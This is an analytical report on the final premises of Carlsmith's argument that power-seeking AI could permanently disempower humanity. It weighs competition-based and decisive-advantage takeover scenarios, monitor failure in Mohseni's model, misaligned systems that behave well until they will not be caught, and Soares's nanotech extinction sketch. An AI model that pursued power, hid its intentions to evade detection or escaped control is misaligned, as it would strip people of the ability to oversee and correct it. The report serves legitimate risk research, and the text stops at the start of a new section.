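# From AI power-seeking to permanent human disempowerment: the last two steps of the argument

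## What the last two steps of the argument claim

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or ruin its long-term prospects. Some ways this could happen require only a malicious person with a powerful tool. This report is about the case where AI systems gain power against their makers' wishes and people are unable to take it back.

Money, computing hardware and political influence help with almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well may try to get them whatever its goal is. Misaligned power-seeking means that an AI system tries to gain or keep power in ways its makers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Unlike the contamination from a nuclear meltdown, an AI system with the wrong objective might try to spread and to resist efforts to contain it, and it might be cleverer than the people trying to stop it.

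### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this worry into an argument with six premises. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. Each premise supposes that the earlier ones are true, and all six are about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness ("APS systems").
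2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, doing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking, or some of it, "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity".
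6. "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe."

Premise 5 is the disempowerment step and premise 6 is the catastrophe step. Both have received less attention than the earlier premises. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, also separates these two steps, but she reviews evidence about misalignment and power-seeking, which come earlier in the argument.

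A system can have the three properties in premise 1 without being superintelligent. It has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent how gaining power over people would affect its plans. A system with all three properties can still be worse than people at many other tasks, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold and warns that some APS systems might not be very threatening even in aggregate. So the first four premises could all be true even if AI systems are too weak to make the fifth true.

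Premise 5 also has a shorter wording. Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length, and that version appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reproduces its premises, adding labels and dropping the conditional form. It gives premise 5 as "This problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity", without the qualifiers "in aggregate" and "permanently". Carlsmith probably had not changed his mind, since the abstract of the 2021 report already contained the same short sentence. But the longer wording is the one to argue about, because its qualifiers determine which futures satisfy the premise.

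### The qualifiers

"In aggregate" means that no single AI system has to take over the world. Premise 5 covers unipolar outcomes, in which one system or actor dominates. That would require a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. The premise also covers multipolar outcomes, in which many systems of comparable power compete and bargain with one another and humans no longer have the power to compete. This makes it much broader than a claim that a single system will dominate. Carlsmith compares humans in this position to chimpanzees, which are disempowered even though no one person or government rules the earth.

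The tilde in "~all of humanity" means "nearly all", so the premise could still be true if a few people on a remote island remained free. It would not be satisfied if an AI system seized only one large country. The argument also doesn't cover a dictator who uses obedient AI systems to subjugate everyone else, because nearly everyone would then have lost power to a human whose systems were working as intended.

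The word "permanently" matters most in premise 5. Ten years of machine rule followed by a successful revolt would be among the worst events in history, but premise 5 would still be false. Premise 6 also depends on permanence. If people later recovered from the loss, much of the long-term future would remain intact, and premise 6 would be hard to believe. People living through a takeover could see that they had lost power, but they could not confirm premise 5, because they could not know that their descendants would never regain it. Premise 5 would hold if everyone died, and it would also hold if billions of people lived on in comfort with no say in anything that mattered.

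The word "unintentional" appears in neither premise, but "this power-seeking" refers back to the unintended behaviour in premise 4, and Carlsmith makes the qualifier explicit when he discusses premise 6. He does not think humans have some deep right to rule over the AI systems they build. He writes that sharing power with them may turn out to be the right path, so long as humanity chooses it deliberately and with understanding. Without the qualifier, the argument would cover a careful, democratic handover as well as a coup. However, Carlsmith also counts power-seeking as unintended when the developers thought it likely and deployed the system anyway, and he concedes that this way of drawing the line "isn't particularly principled".

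Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically reach. People disagree about what makes a future valuable, and Thorstad notes that one could reject premise 6 by arguing that whatever replaced us might be wiser than we are.

### Five kinds of take-off

Many accounts of AI risk involve a machine that becomes vastly more capable in a matter of days. The general term for a rise from one level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one is take-off. Carlsmith separates five versions of the idea that people tend to run together:

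- In a fast take-off, the rise takes very little time.
- In a discontinuous take-off, it goes much faster than an extrapolation from past progress would have predicted.
- A concentrated take-off leaves one actor or group with far more powerful AI than anyone else. That actor may be a misaligned AI system.
- In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI progress, and the feedback makes growth explosive for at least some period.
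- In recursive self-improvement, one particular system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again, and so on.

Any of these can happen without some of the others. Progress might be very fast but still follow earlier trends, with several companies tied for the lead and no feedback loop driving it. Feedback loops can also weaken and stop.

Carlsmith assumes none of the five. He does think speed matters, because a faster rise leaves people less time to learn from failures and makes a lead of a few months a larger lead in capability. But he also sees serious risk in slow and widely shared progress. If nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in misaligned ways, and those systems drove most of the world's scientific and economic growth, the human position would seem "tenuous" to him, whatever kind of take-off had led there.

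### Between a trillion dollars and everything

Premise 4 describes a high-impact failure, and Carlsmith gives $1 trillion in damage as an example of the scale. He compares this to about six Hurricane Katrinas, at some $160 billion each in 2021 dollars. He also cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. The Covid-19 estimate is sixteen times the threshold, yet the pandemic did not come close to ending human control. Dollars of damage are also a poor measure of power gained, since a thousand botched thefts and sabotaged factories could add up to $1 trillion without giving the AI systems responsible any more power.

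Motive is another part of the gap, because an AI system might seek some power, even harmfully, without seeking all of it. Similarly, most people want money, as Thorstad points out, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants total and permanent control over humanity.

Before misaligned power-seeking leads to disempowerment, one hopes, people will usually notice it and stop the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. In the easiest case the attempt fails, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Such a case can serve as a warning shot, an early and containable incident that shows people there is a problem.

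A local gain is harder to undo. Carlsmith's example is a system that has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. It may control nothing important yet, but removing every copy could be very difficult.

Larger gains may still be reversible. Carlsmith finds it plausible that failures will become more severe, with deployed systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure and manipulating people on a large scale, and that humans will manage to contain them. A frightening enough incident might lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on certain systems. If humans did contain the failures, premise 5 would be false even if the total harm far exceeded $1 trillion. The alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost capability of using an aligned system instead of a riskier one, could prevent this recovery. If the tax is high, people who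 rely on aligned systems to police riskier ones will be at a disadvantage.

People and AI systems might also end up sharing power. Humans might be unable to remove a system without shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer, and might prefer a compromise that confined it to a limited domain. They would then still have leverage, meaning whatever lets people bargain or resist: labour, money, votes, force, and control of things that others need. Premise 5 would be false, at least for the moment. But Carlsmith thinks the situation would probably be "quite dire" by that stage, and the compromise might not last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power and chances to do so.

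Premise 5 is true only at the far end of this range, where nearly everyone has lost their leverage and cannot recover it.

### Why power for AI need not mean less power for people

Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, argues that the inference from "AI systems have power" to "people don't" confuses two meanings of the word. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things. When someone gains illegitimate power over you, you necessarily lose power. But someone can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients who recover.

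The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. So even if AI systems gain an enormous amount of it, it doesn't follow that people lose any. To show that they do, the argument needs a further claim, which Bales thinks researchers have comparatively neglected.

He distinguishes three kinds of loss to find out what that claim would have to be. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means humanity has lost its influence over where civilization goes. A chimpanzee in a well-run reserve, for example, is healthy and well fed but has no say in whether the reserve stays open. Carlsmith's premise seems closest to disenfranchisement.

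AI systems might cause these losses by taking control of people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off or building a rival. Bales sees two weak points in this claim. First, the systems would have to be strong enough to control humans, yet weak enough to benefit from human work or be threatened by human resistance, and perhaps no system would be both. Second, force would have to work better than trade, and an AI system that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it. War harms even the winner, and people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. In a multipolar world, they might also find allies among the other AI systems.

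The other possibility is that AI systems, even without any interest in people, could leave too little for anyone else by acquiring land, energy and factories for their own purposes. How much a system would acquire depends largely on the scope of its goals. A system whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, would always have reason to acquire more. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether future systems will have such unbounded goals.

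One of Bales's cases shows how broadly the word "disempowerment" could apply. In it, humans keep most of Earth's resources and flourish here, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. Nobody is incapacitated, but humanity has no say in the overwhelming majority of what happens from then on. Bales leaves it partly open whether to call this disempowerment. The case also poses a difficulty for Carlsmith's argument, because a reader who calls it disempowerment will find premise 5 easier to accept but premise 6 harder.

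Bales grants that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than people and pursue unbounded goals, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. His paper assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, so his doubts concern the disempowerment step itself and add to any doubts about the earlier premises.

### Carlsmith's own numbers

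In 2021, Carlsmith gave premise 5 a probability of 40%, assuming the first four premises were true. He saw a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity, and he did not think the first would necessarily lead to the second, especially if take-off were slow. But he also felt that if misaligned systems had already done as much harm as premise 4 describes, things would be "looking dire", and the world might or might not respond effectively at that point.

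Carlsmith gave premise 6 a probability of 95%, with very little argument. He wrote that he had not thought about it much, but that permanent and unintentional disempowerment seemed very likely to be catastrophic for the value of the future.

The first four premises had 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 13.5%. The last two then bring the total down to roughly 5%:

0.135 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

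Nearly all of that reduction is due to premise 5. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 90% would more than double the total, from 5.1% to about 11.6%, while making premise 6 certain would raise it only to 5.4%. Carlsmith treated all of these figures as rough. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six premises.

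In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell from it whether he had become more pessimistic about the disempowerment step or about an earlier step.

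## The case that humans lose by being outcompeted

Carlsmith gave the disempowerment step a 40% probability, and his case for it is mostly about competition. In his scenario, misaligned AI systems become better than people at science, business, persuasion and other things that bring power, and the people trying to correct the problem can't keep up. He points out that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, for example by selling goods and services that people want.

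Carlsmith also thinks the systems' bid for power could fail. They would have to overcome any opposition, and a world with APS systems would probably have much better defences than the world of 2021, some of them using AI. Outperforming the best individual worker at a task is also easier than outperforming the best organizations with the best tools. So he needs a reason to think the opposition would fall behind.

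### Rivals that leave people out

When loggers, farmers and governments compete for a forest, the chimpanzees living there have no say in the outcome. Carlsmith, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, describes AI development as an attempt to build "something akin to a second advanced species", but he calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing deliberate to shape human evolution, whereas AI developers have a good deal of control over how their systems turn out.

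Aschenbrenner (2021), who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, objected in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that competition usually keeps misaligned agents in check. He considers Amazon and China, for example, to be powerful and misaligned with the rest of humanity, but neither has taken over the world. Carlsmith replied with a toy example in which several very powerful AI systems each try to maximize the number of clicks on a different website. The systems are evenly matched, so none can take over, but humans and the institutions that serve them can no longer compete with any of them. Carlsmith expects that people in this world would lose their power and that the future would be built around clicks.

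The balance of power in this example protects the click-maximizers from one another, and it would protect people only if they were strong enough to be part of it. Competition among misaligned systems can also help people under other conditions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes a doctor who consults AI models from several drug companies, each biased towards its own company's drugs. The biases cancel out, so the doctor can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. This works because the doctor's goals are an average of the models' goals, whereas any average of the click-maximizers' goals is still to maximize clicks. The doctor is also a customer whom the companies need to please, while the people in Carlsmith's example may have nothing the systems want.

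Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that many different systems would fail in a correlated way and then collaborate. Carlsmith replies that the strongest systems could all be misaligned without collaborating. If nobody knows how to build an aligned APS system, every APS system that gets built will be misaligned. The same would happen if a method existed but worked only on weak systems or cost too much.

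People might give such systems influence even if they knew about the danger. Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines, cure cancer and plan election campaigns. They don't care about helping people, but they will do the work if the incentives are right, and they would seize power if this got them more food and entertainment. People would face strong pressure to use them in a pandemic. A candidate who refused their help would lose to one who accepted it, and companies and armies would face the same choice. The chimpanzees could become powerful without deceiving anyone.

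### Why correction might fail

Correction would fail most easily if AI improved too quickly. Suppose a serious accident leads to a new law that takes two years to pass. If AI systems are doing most AI research by then, the law may deal with systems that nobody uses any more. Rapid progress would also disrupt much else in society, so governments would have other emergencies to handle at the same time.

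Slower progress would help, but people could watch the failures get worse for years and still not stop them. Recalling a product removes one dangerous system, but if its developer doesn't know why the system sought power, the replacement may seek it too. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response would probably have to address at least one of the underlying causes: the difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to use risky systems, and the number of actors able to take the risk. Early failures might prompt people to do this, although he doubts that warnings would be enough.

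Even if alignment is solved, humans might still be outcompeted if the alignment tax, the performance lost by making a system aligned, is high. Suppose an aligned system can do only half as much research per dollar as a riskier one. A cautious company that uses it will fall behind its competitors, and a police force that uses it to catch misaligned systems will have the weaker tools. Strong coordination could remove this disadvantage by making everyone use aligned systems. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states seeking more international influence will probably direct the building of the most powerful systems, and such states would be reluctant to accept a disadvantage that their rivals avoided.

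Finally, some misaligned systems might behave well for years after deployment. A system with long-term goals has reason to wait if people would probably catch it and shut it down. It might stop waiting if other misaligned systems had already thrown society into disorder. Many systems might then turn on people at about the same time without coordinating, and people would have learned very little about the risk from the years of good behaviour.

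An easy and reliable way to align the strongest systems would remove the alignment tax and most of the danger from systems that wait for a better chance to act, and it would make rapid progress less frightening. Much of Carlsmith's case therefore depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which is also the subject of his third premise. His 40% assumes that premise is true, so it already assumes that alignment is hard.

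### Two ways to stay competitive

In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith describes two ways people could keep up with misaligned APS systems. They could build equally strong aligned APS systems or rely on other advantages.

People who took the first route would not have to compete themselves. Carlsmith returned to this point in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He is confident that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive in almost every job, but he thinks human values might still compete. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't need to be good at fighting, because the guard's labour serves the parent's values. Aligned AI systems could serve people's values in the same way.

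The talk also divides the alignment tax into two kinds. One comes from the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals you choose, and technical research could reduce it. The other comes from the goals themselves. A system that refuses to lie, or that has to protect fragile human bodies, may be at a disadvantage against a system without such constraints, even if both do what their makers intended. Equal capability may therefore not be enough for the first route to work.

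The second route relies on people's other advantages. People start with most of the world's military power and control its computing hardware, and they could use narrower AI tools, good cybersecurity and even misaligned systems they had managed to put to useful work. Carlsmith calls this "a temporary fix if it works at all". These advantages would have to hold against stronger and stronger systems, so people would eventually need to build competitive aligned systems or coordinate to a degree he thinks may not be plausible.

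Using one misaligned system against another is also hard to do safely. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be fairly easy to tell a military AI to fight an enemy's AI. Carlsmith replies that anyone who wanted their system to win would be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy, which would make it more dangerous to its owner. Controlling it well enough to make it fight in the right way would be nearly as hard as aligning it.

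I think Carlsmith is right that the second route would need constant renewal, but "temporary" could mean several decades, and people could use that time to work on alignment. His argument also assumes that agentic planning and strategic awareness give a system a real advantage in gaining power. He finds this highly plausible but not guaranteed. He says it would be a great comfort if it were false, because people could then defend themselves with non-agentic AI tools.

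### An illustration with growth rates

A simple calculation shows how a small group of systems could overtake everyone else. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that misaligned AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and increase their holdings by 30% a year, while everyone else's grow by 10%. After *t* years, the ratio of the systems' resources to everyone else's is

(1/99) × (1.30/1.10)^*t*

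The two sides are equal when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.10), or about 27.5 years. If the systems' holdings grow by 100% a year, it takes about 8 years. The difference in growth rates matters much more than the starting share. With a starting share of 0.01%, a hundred times smaller, systems growing at 30% would still reach half in about 55 years. But if they started at 1% and grew at 11%, only one percentage point faster than everyone else, they would need about 500 years.

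People don't get poorer in this model. At 30% growth, they have nearly 14 times as much as they started with by the time the systems own half of everything. They might not notice that anything was wrong, or might not mind.

The model leaves out most of what people disagree about. In it, people cannot respond by taxing the systems, seizing their assets or switching them off. It treats the misaligned systems as one bloc, though they might fight each other, and it assumes that growth never slows as land or energy runs short. It also equates a share of resources with a share of power, but an owner of half the world's factories still needs someone to enforce its property rights.

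It also doesn't explain why the misaligned systems grow faster. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts with the same 1% and 99% split and describes how people might keep their share. They could divide into 99 groups that each hold 1%. If every group were as good as the AI at gaining influence, none of the hundred competitors would have an edge, and the AI would still have about 1% at the end. This requires people to have AI that is as good as the unaligned AI at gaining influence, which is the first of Carlsmith's two routes.

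*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) gives one reason for a gap in growth rates. In the paper's model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share of its resources to people and a misaligned one leaves nothing, so the misaligned variant spreads unless people penalize it enough. The expected penalty is the chance of catching the variant times the fraction of its resources that people then take. For example, suppose aligned variants give people 10%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and people take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 25% and the misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch only one in ten, the expected penalty is 5% and the misaligned variants take over.

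The monitors might be AI systems too, and some might be misaligned. Mohseni assumes that detection gets worse as misaligned variants make up more of the population. With the 25% penalty, the misaligned variants then still die out if they make up less than 60% of the population, but take over if they make up more. So a policy that works well when misalignment is rare could fail completely once it is common.

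### Whether shared power would last

Carlsmith doubts that a power-sharing compromise would last, but in his reply to Aschenbrenner he is somewhat more hopeful about the period before AI systems become overwhelmingly strong. He expects people and various misaligned systems to trade and bargain in complicated ways, rather than all AI systems uniting against humanity.

Mohseni models what would happen to such bargains as AI improved. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them resources only if it gets something in return, or if people could hurt it by refusing to cooperate. Suppose that people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going. The AI can gain by giving people that 10% if it would lose 30% of its output without their cooperation, but not if it would lose only 5%, unless people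 could hurt it in other ways. Even if it would lose 30%, an AI with enough bargaining power might offer people only what it took to keep them working.

The AI may also be unable to commit to a deal. If people expect it to be much stronger in ten years, they should expect it to demand better terms then. They might therefore stop AI development now, even though both sides would gain from continuing if the AI could bind itself to fair terms. Any mechanism for enforcing the deal would have to work against an AI that might later outthink whoever was enforcing it. Mohseni concludes that such mechanisms are most likely to work if people create them while they still have leverage.

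Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He considers an AI that cares nothing for people and is too strong for any government to punish. If people can move to the territory of a rival AI, the local one has reason to take only part of what they produce, so that they stay. Even an AI without rivals might prefer to tax people, because if it took everything they would produce less the next year. Thompson's condition for taxing is

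δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Here *S* is what the AI gets by taking everything this year, *s* is what it gets each year after that, *T* is what it gets each year by taxing, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures its patience. If *S* is 100, *s* is 20 and *T* is 60, the AI taxes people when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan.

But Thompson assumes that *s* is smaller than *T*, so the AI does worse in later years if it has ruined its human workers. An AI with good enough robots could take people's land and factories and run them itself. If this raised *s* to 70, δ would have to be more than 1, and no amount of patience would make taxing worthwhile. Thompson answers that people would still have a comparative advantage in some work, because the AI could put its computing power to better use elsewhere. Mohseni replies that this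 shows only that people would add something to production. To keep their standard of living, they would have to add more value than the AI could get from the resources they needed.

The two models differ on how well people would live, which is not quite the question in premise 5. Thompson calls his AI without rivals a "rational autocrat", whose subjects could be fairly prosperous but have no say in how it ruled. If they could never get rid of it, premise 5 would be true. Mohseni's main test is also whether people are better off than before AI, which they could be without any political power. Thompson's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that misaligned AI would kill everyone than to doubt that it would disempower them.

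### Dung's version of the step

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar argument with five premises and a deadline of 2100. The first four are that people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. The fifth is that the attempt will succeed. Dung defines "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried, so the fifth premise is nearly true by definition. It could be false only if the AI took until after 2100 to succeed.

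Similarly, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) supposes that a misaligned artificial general intelligence is able to dominate humanity, and argues that the system would have good reason to do so.

Defining capability this way is acceptable, but it moves the hard question to Dung's first premise. Someone who thinks that people would contain a misaligned AI, perhaps with the help of aligned AI, can accept the fifth premise and deny that the AI is "capable" in Dung's sense. To answer them, Dung has to show that people could build an AI that would defeat the defences in place at the time.

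Dung's evidence is that humans came to dominate other mammals through their cognitive abilities, and that AI systems would have further advantages, such as speed, easy copying and close coordination. They might also improve AI research, and people might hand them control of important infrastructure. These are good reasons to expect AI systems to be powerful, but they don't settle whether people with strong AI of their own would lose. Dung spends little time on this question because he finds it clear that sufficiently intelligent systems could disempower humanity. The objections he considers to his first premise are therefore mostly about whether anyone could build such systems by 2100.

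Dung's wording also fits the click-maximizers badly. People lose their power even though no click-maximizer could defeat all the others and none needs to be trying to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's phrase "in aggregate" covers this case directly, while Dung would have to treat all the rivals together as one AI that was capable of disempowering humanity and trying to do it.

Because of these differences, we shouldn't compare Carlsmith's 40% for his fifth premise with the near certainty of Dung's. Carlsmith is estimating how likely systems that have already done great harm are to go on to win, while Dung's fifth premise covers only systems that would win if they tried.

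## The case that total defeat is almost certain

Carlsmith gives the disempowerment step a probability of 40%, which leaves a substantial chance that AI systems do enormous damage and then lose. Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that chance is very small. Soares and Yudkowsky work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and Kokotajlo is a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Soares and Kokotajlo both reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave premise 5 or its equivalent a probability of 95%.

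Kokotajlo thinks much of the optimism about this step depends on early warnings, and that people could fail to get suitable ones in many ways. Soares (2021) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies and a colleague's summaries of Soares's answers.

### Better thinking as a route to power

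Soares thinks an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, such as the ability to wipe out humanity in an afternoon. This worries him much more than an AI that makes a lot of money on the stock market. He also thinks such an advantage is easier to use against people than on their behalf. People who wanted to use AI to end the danger would have to stop anyone else from deploying a system that could destroy the world, and then hand control to some process they could trust with the future. An AI indifferent to people would have many cruder options. In his example, it builds microscopic machines that spread unnoticed until they are in everyone's blood, and then kill everyone at once.

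Soares thinks that to do this, an AI would mainly need to think very well. Cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins from instructions, so a mind that understood protein folding well enough could use them to start building other things. It could get money anonymously over the internet and pay people to synthesize RNA without meeting them. Soares also thinks the laws of physics are "full of exploitable hacks", such as electricity and nuclear fission, and that a better mind might find more.

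Finally, he expects an AI's abilities to jump as the quality of its thinking rises. An AI that gets 90% of the way through working out how its nanomachines will behave doesn't get machines with 90% of the impact. He also could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds.

Carlsmith accepts some of this in his replies. He finds the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing, and thinks a model with ten times as many parameters might think much better than its predecessor. But he notes that much of the story depends on nanotechnology and biotechnology, especially combined with unlimited hacking. Without them, he finds it harder to describe how one system would defeat everybody through persuasion, economic productivity or conventional weapons. Soares answers that hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology,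 direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics are easily enough, and that the case is nearly conclusive.

That answer lists several powers that would be sufficient, but it doesn't show that an AI could gain any of them by thinking alone. Writing about the emulation of human brains, Carlsmith finds it plausible that researchers are less than halfway there after more than fifty years of good neuroscience, because the brain is complicated and the work needs a huge amount of data. If designing a working nanomachine is similar, an AI would have to run a long series of experiments, which would take time and equipment and might attract attention. Soares could reply that a much better thinker would need far fewer experiments. His argument depends on that number being small, and I don't know of a way to settle whether it is.

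Carlsmith also asks whether a system could design nanotechnology without the kind of general planning that leads to power-seeking, much as squirrels evolved to hide nuts for the winter without taking other sensible precautions. Soares agrees that if such a narrow system could build what people needed to end the danger, developing it should immediately become the top priority, but he doesn't expect it to be feasible.

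### The narrow band

The narrow-band argument is that if ability jumps in this way, few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to defeat everyone. Soares imagines developers spending all their time getting an AI from rat level to monkey level in some field, after which they "might blow straight past the relevant threshold in a weekend". He would be happy to raise the lower edge of the band to $10 trillion, since he doesn't think a trillion is all that much any more.

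Carlsmith objects that technologies with an apparent all-or-nothing threshold often improve by degrees. A machine can either fly or not, but the first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Similarly, an AI that could almost build nanotechnology might do some impressive things with what it had. Soares agrees that it might, but says this wouldn't let anyone "90%-save the world".

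This reply seems to me to answer a slightly different question. Soares is right that partial success may be useless to people who need to prevent every future catastrophe. But the narrow band concerns what a hostile system could do with partial success, and an almost-finished weapon could well do a trillion dollars of damage. The band is narrow only if nearly all of the destructive power comes with the last bit of understanding.

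Progress in AI since then has included both jumps and steady growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models best fitted three of its capability measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep, although a fourth measure showed no acceleration. A later jump was larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the tasks that Anthropic's best model could complete half the time grew from those that take a person about 12 hours to those that take 87, a sevenfold rise in two months. This shows that abilities can improve abruptly, but the estimate is converted from benchmark scores, and nobody knows how many such jumps separate a trillion dollars of damage from the defeat of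 everyone.

Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about what would happen if an AI landed in the band. Soares expects society to waste the warning, as he thinks it wasted the one from the pandemic. Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people, and humanity stops it by some extreme effort, such as turning off the entire internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He can readily imagine that research bans would follow, and that countries would threaten to bomb anyone who builds a big enough computing cluster. He doesn't expect people to conclude that the AI was just too stupid and that they should build a smarter one.

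Soares concedes that this particular disaster might change people's minds. But he argues that it won't happen, because the range of capability in which an AI could kill 50 million people but not everyone is too narrow to hit.

So he has two separate reasons for a high probability, and a little algebra shows that either could be enough. Let *b* be the chance that the first high-impact failure lands in the band, and let *f* be the chance that people still lose permanently after such a failure. If a failure above the band always leads to permanent defeat, the probability of premise 5 is

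(1 − *b*) + *b* × *f*

With *b* at 80% and *f* at 25%, this comes to 40%, which matches Carlsmith's figure, though he didn't derive it this way. If we lower only *b*, to 10%, the total rises to 92.5%. If we raise only *f*, to 90%, it rises to 92%. Someone who trusts governments to react well to a disaster could therefore still end up close to Soares's estimate if they accepted that the band is narrow.

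Carlsmith was sympathetic to this part of the argument. He replied that he had "been thinking for a bit about revising my probability on premise 5" to reflect a stronger correlation between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment.

A greater correlation wouldn't necessarily mean a greater risk, though. Given his first three premises, Carlsmith's numbers imply a 26% chance that AI systems disempower humanity, a 39% chance that they do huge damage but don't disempower it, and a 35% chance of no high-impact failure. Suppose he became convinced that the middle outcome was impossible. Premise 5 would then be certain given premise 4, but he would still have to reassign the 39%. If he moved it all to disempowerment, the risk would rise from 26% to 65%. If he moved it all to no high-impact failure, the risk would stay at 26%, and the probability of premise 4 would fall from 65% to 26%.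 Soares would move most of it to disempowerment because he expects developers to keep going until they have built something above the band, an expectation the narrow-band argument also depends on.

### The book and two of its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict who would win a fight between humanity and a superintelligence without predicting how. A beginner playing chess against a strong computer program can be quite sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. They tell one story of a defeat, in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and secretly builds up its power, but they present it as an illustration and expect a real defeat to happen differently.

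The comparison with chess supports the claim that a vastly superior AI would win well, but it gives weaker support to premise 5, which is about the first systems to do great harm, whether or not they are vastly superior. Chess players also start with equal pieces, while people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and computers. A beginner might well beat a chess program that had to play without its queen and rooks.

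The book's other main argument on this point is that people get only one try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they have to align an AI before it is strong enough to kill everyone, and the methods they tested on weaker systems then have to work on a stronger one. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this argument depends on a sudden leap in capability, which the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, each generation differs only somewhat from the last, and people can learn as they go. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism in his review and added that people could use earlier AI systems to help make later ones safe.

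Even with gradual progress, there would be a first day on which AI could win if it tried. So the objection doesn't refute the argument that there is only one try, but it does make it much weaker, because engineers who had safely run a system almost as strong as the new one would have better evidence than engineers who had seen only much weaker ones. That evidence would still mislead them if the earlier system had behaved well only because it was too weak to win.

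### How fast AI research is speeding up

Fast progress would make a jump over the band more likely, and the most direct route to fast progress would be for AI to do AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect this to cause a rapid acceleration that people could struggle to understand or control, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools.

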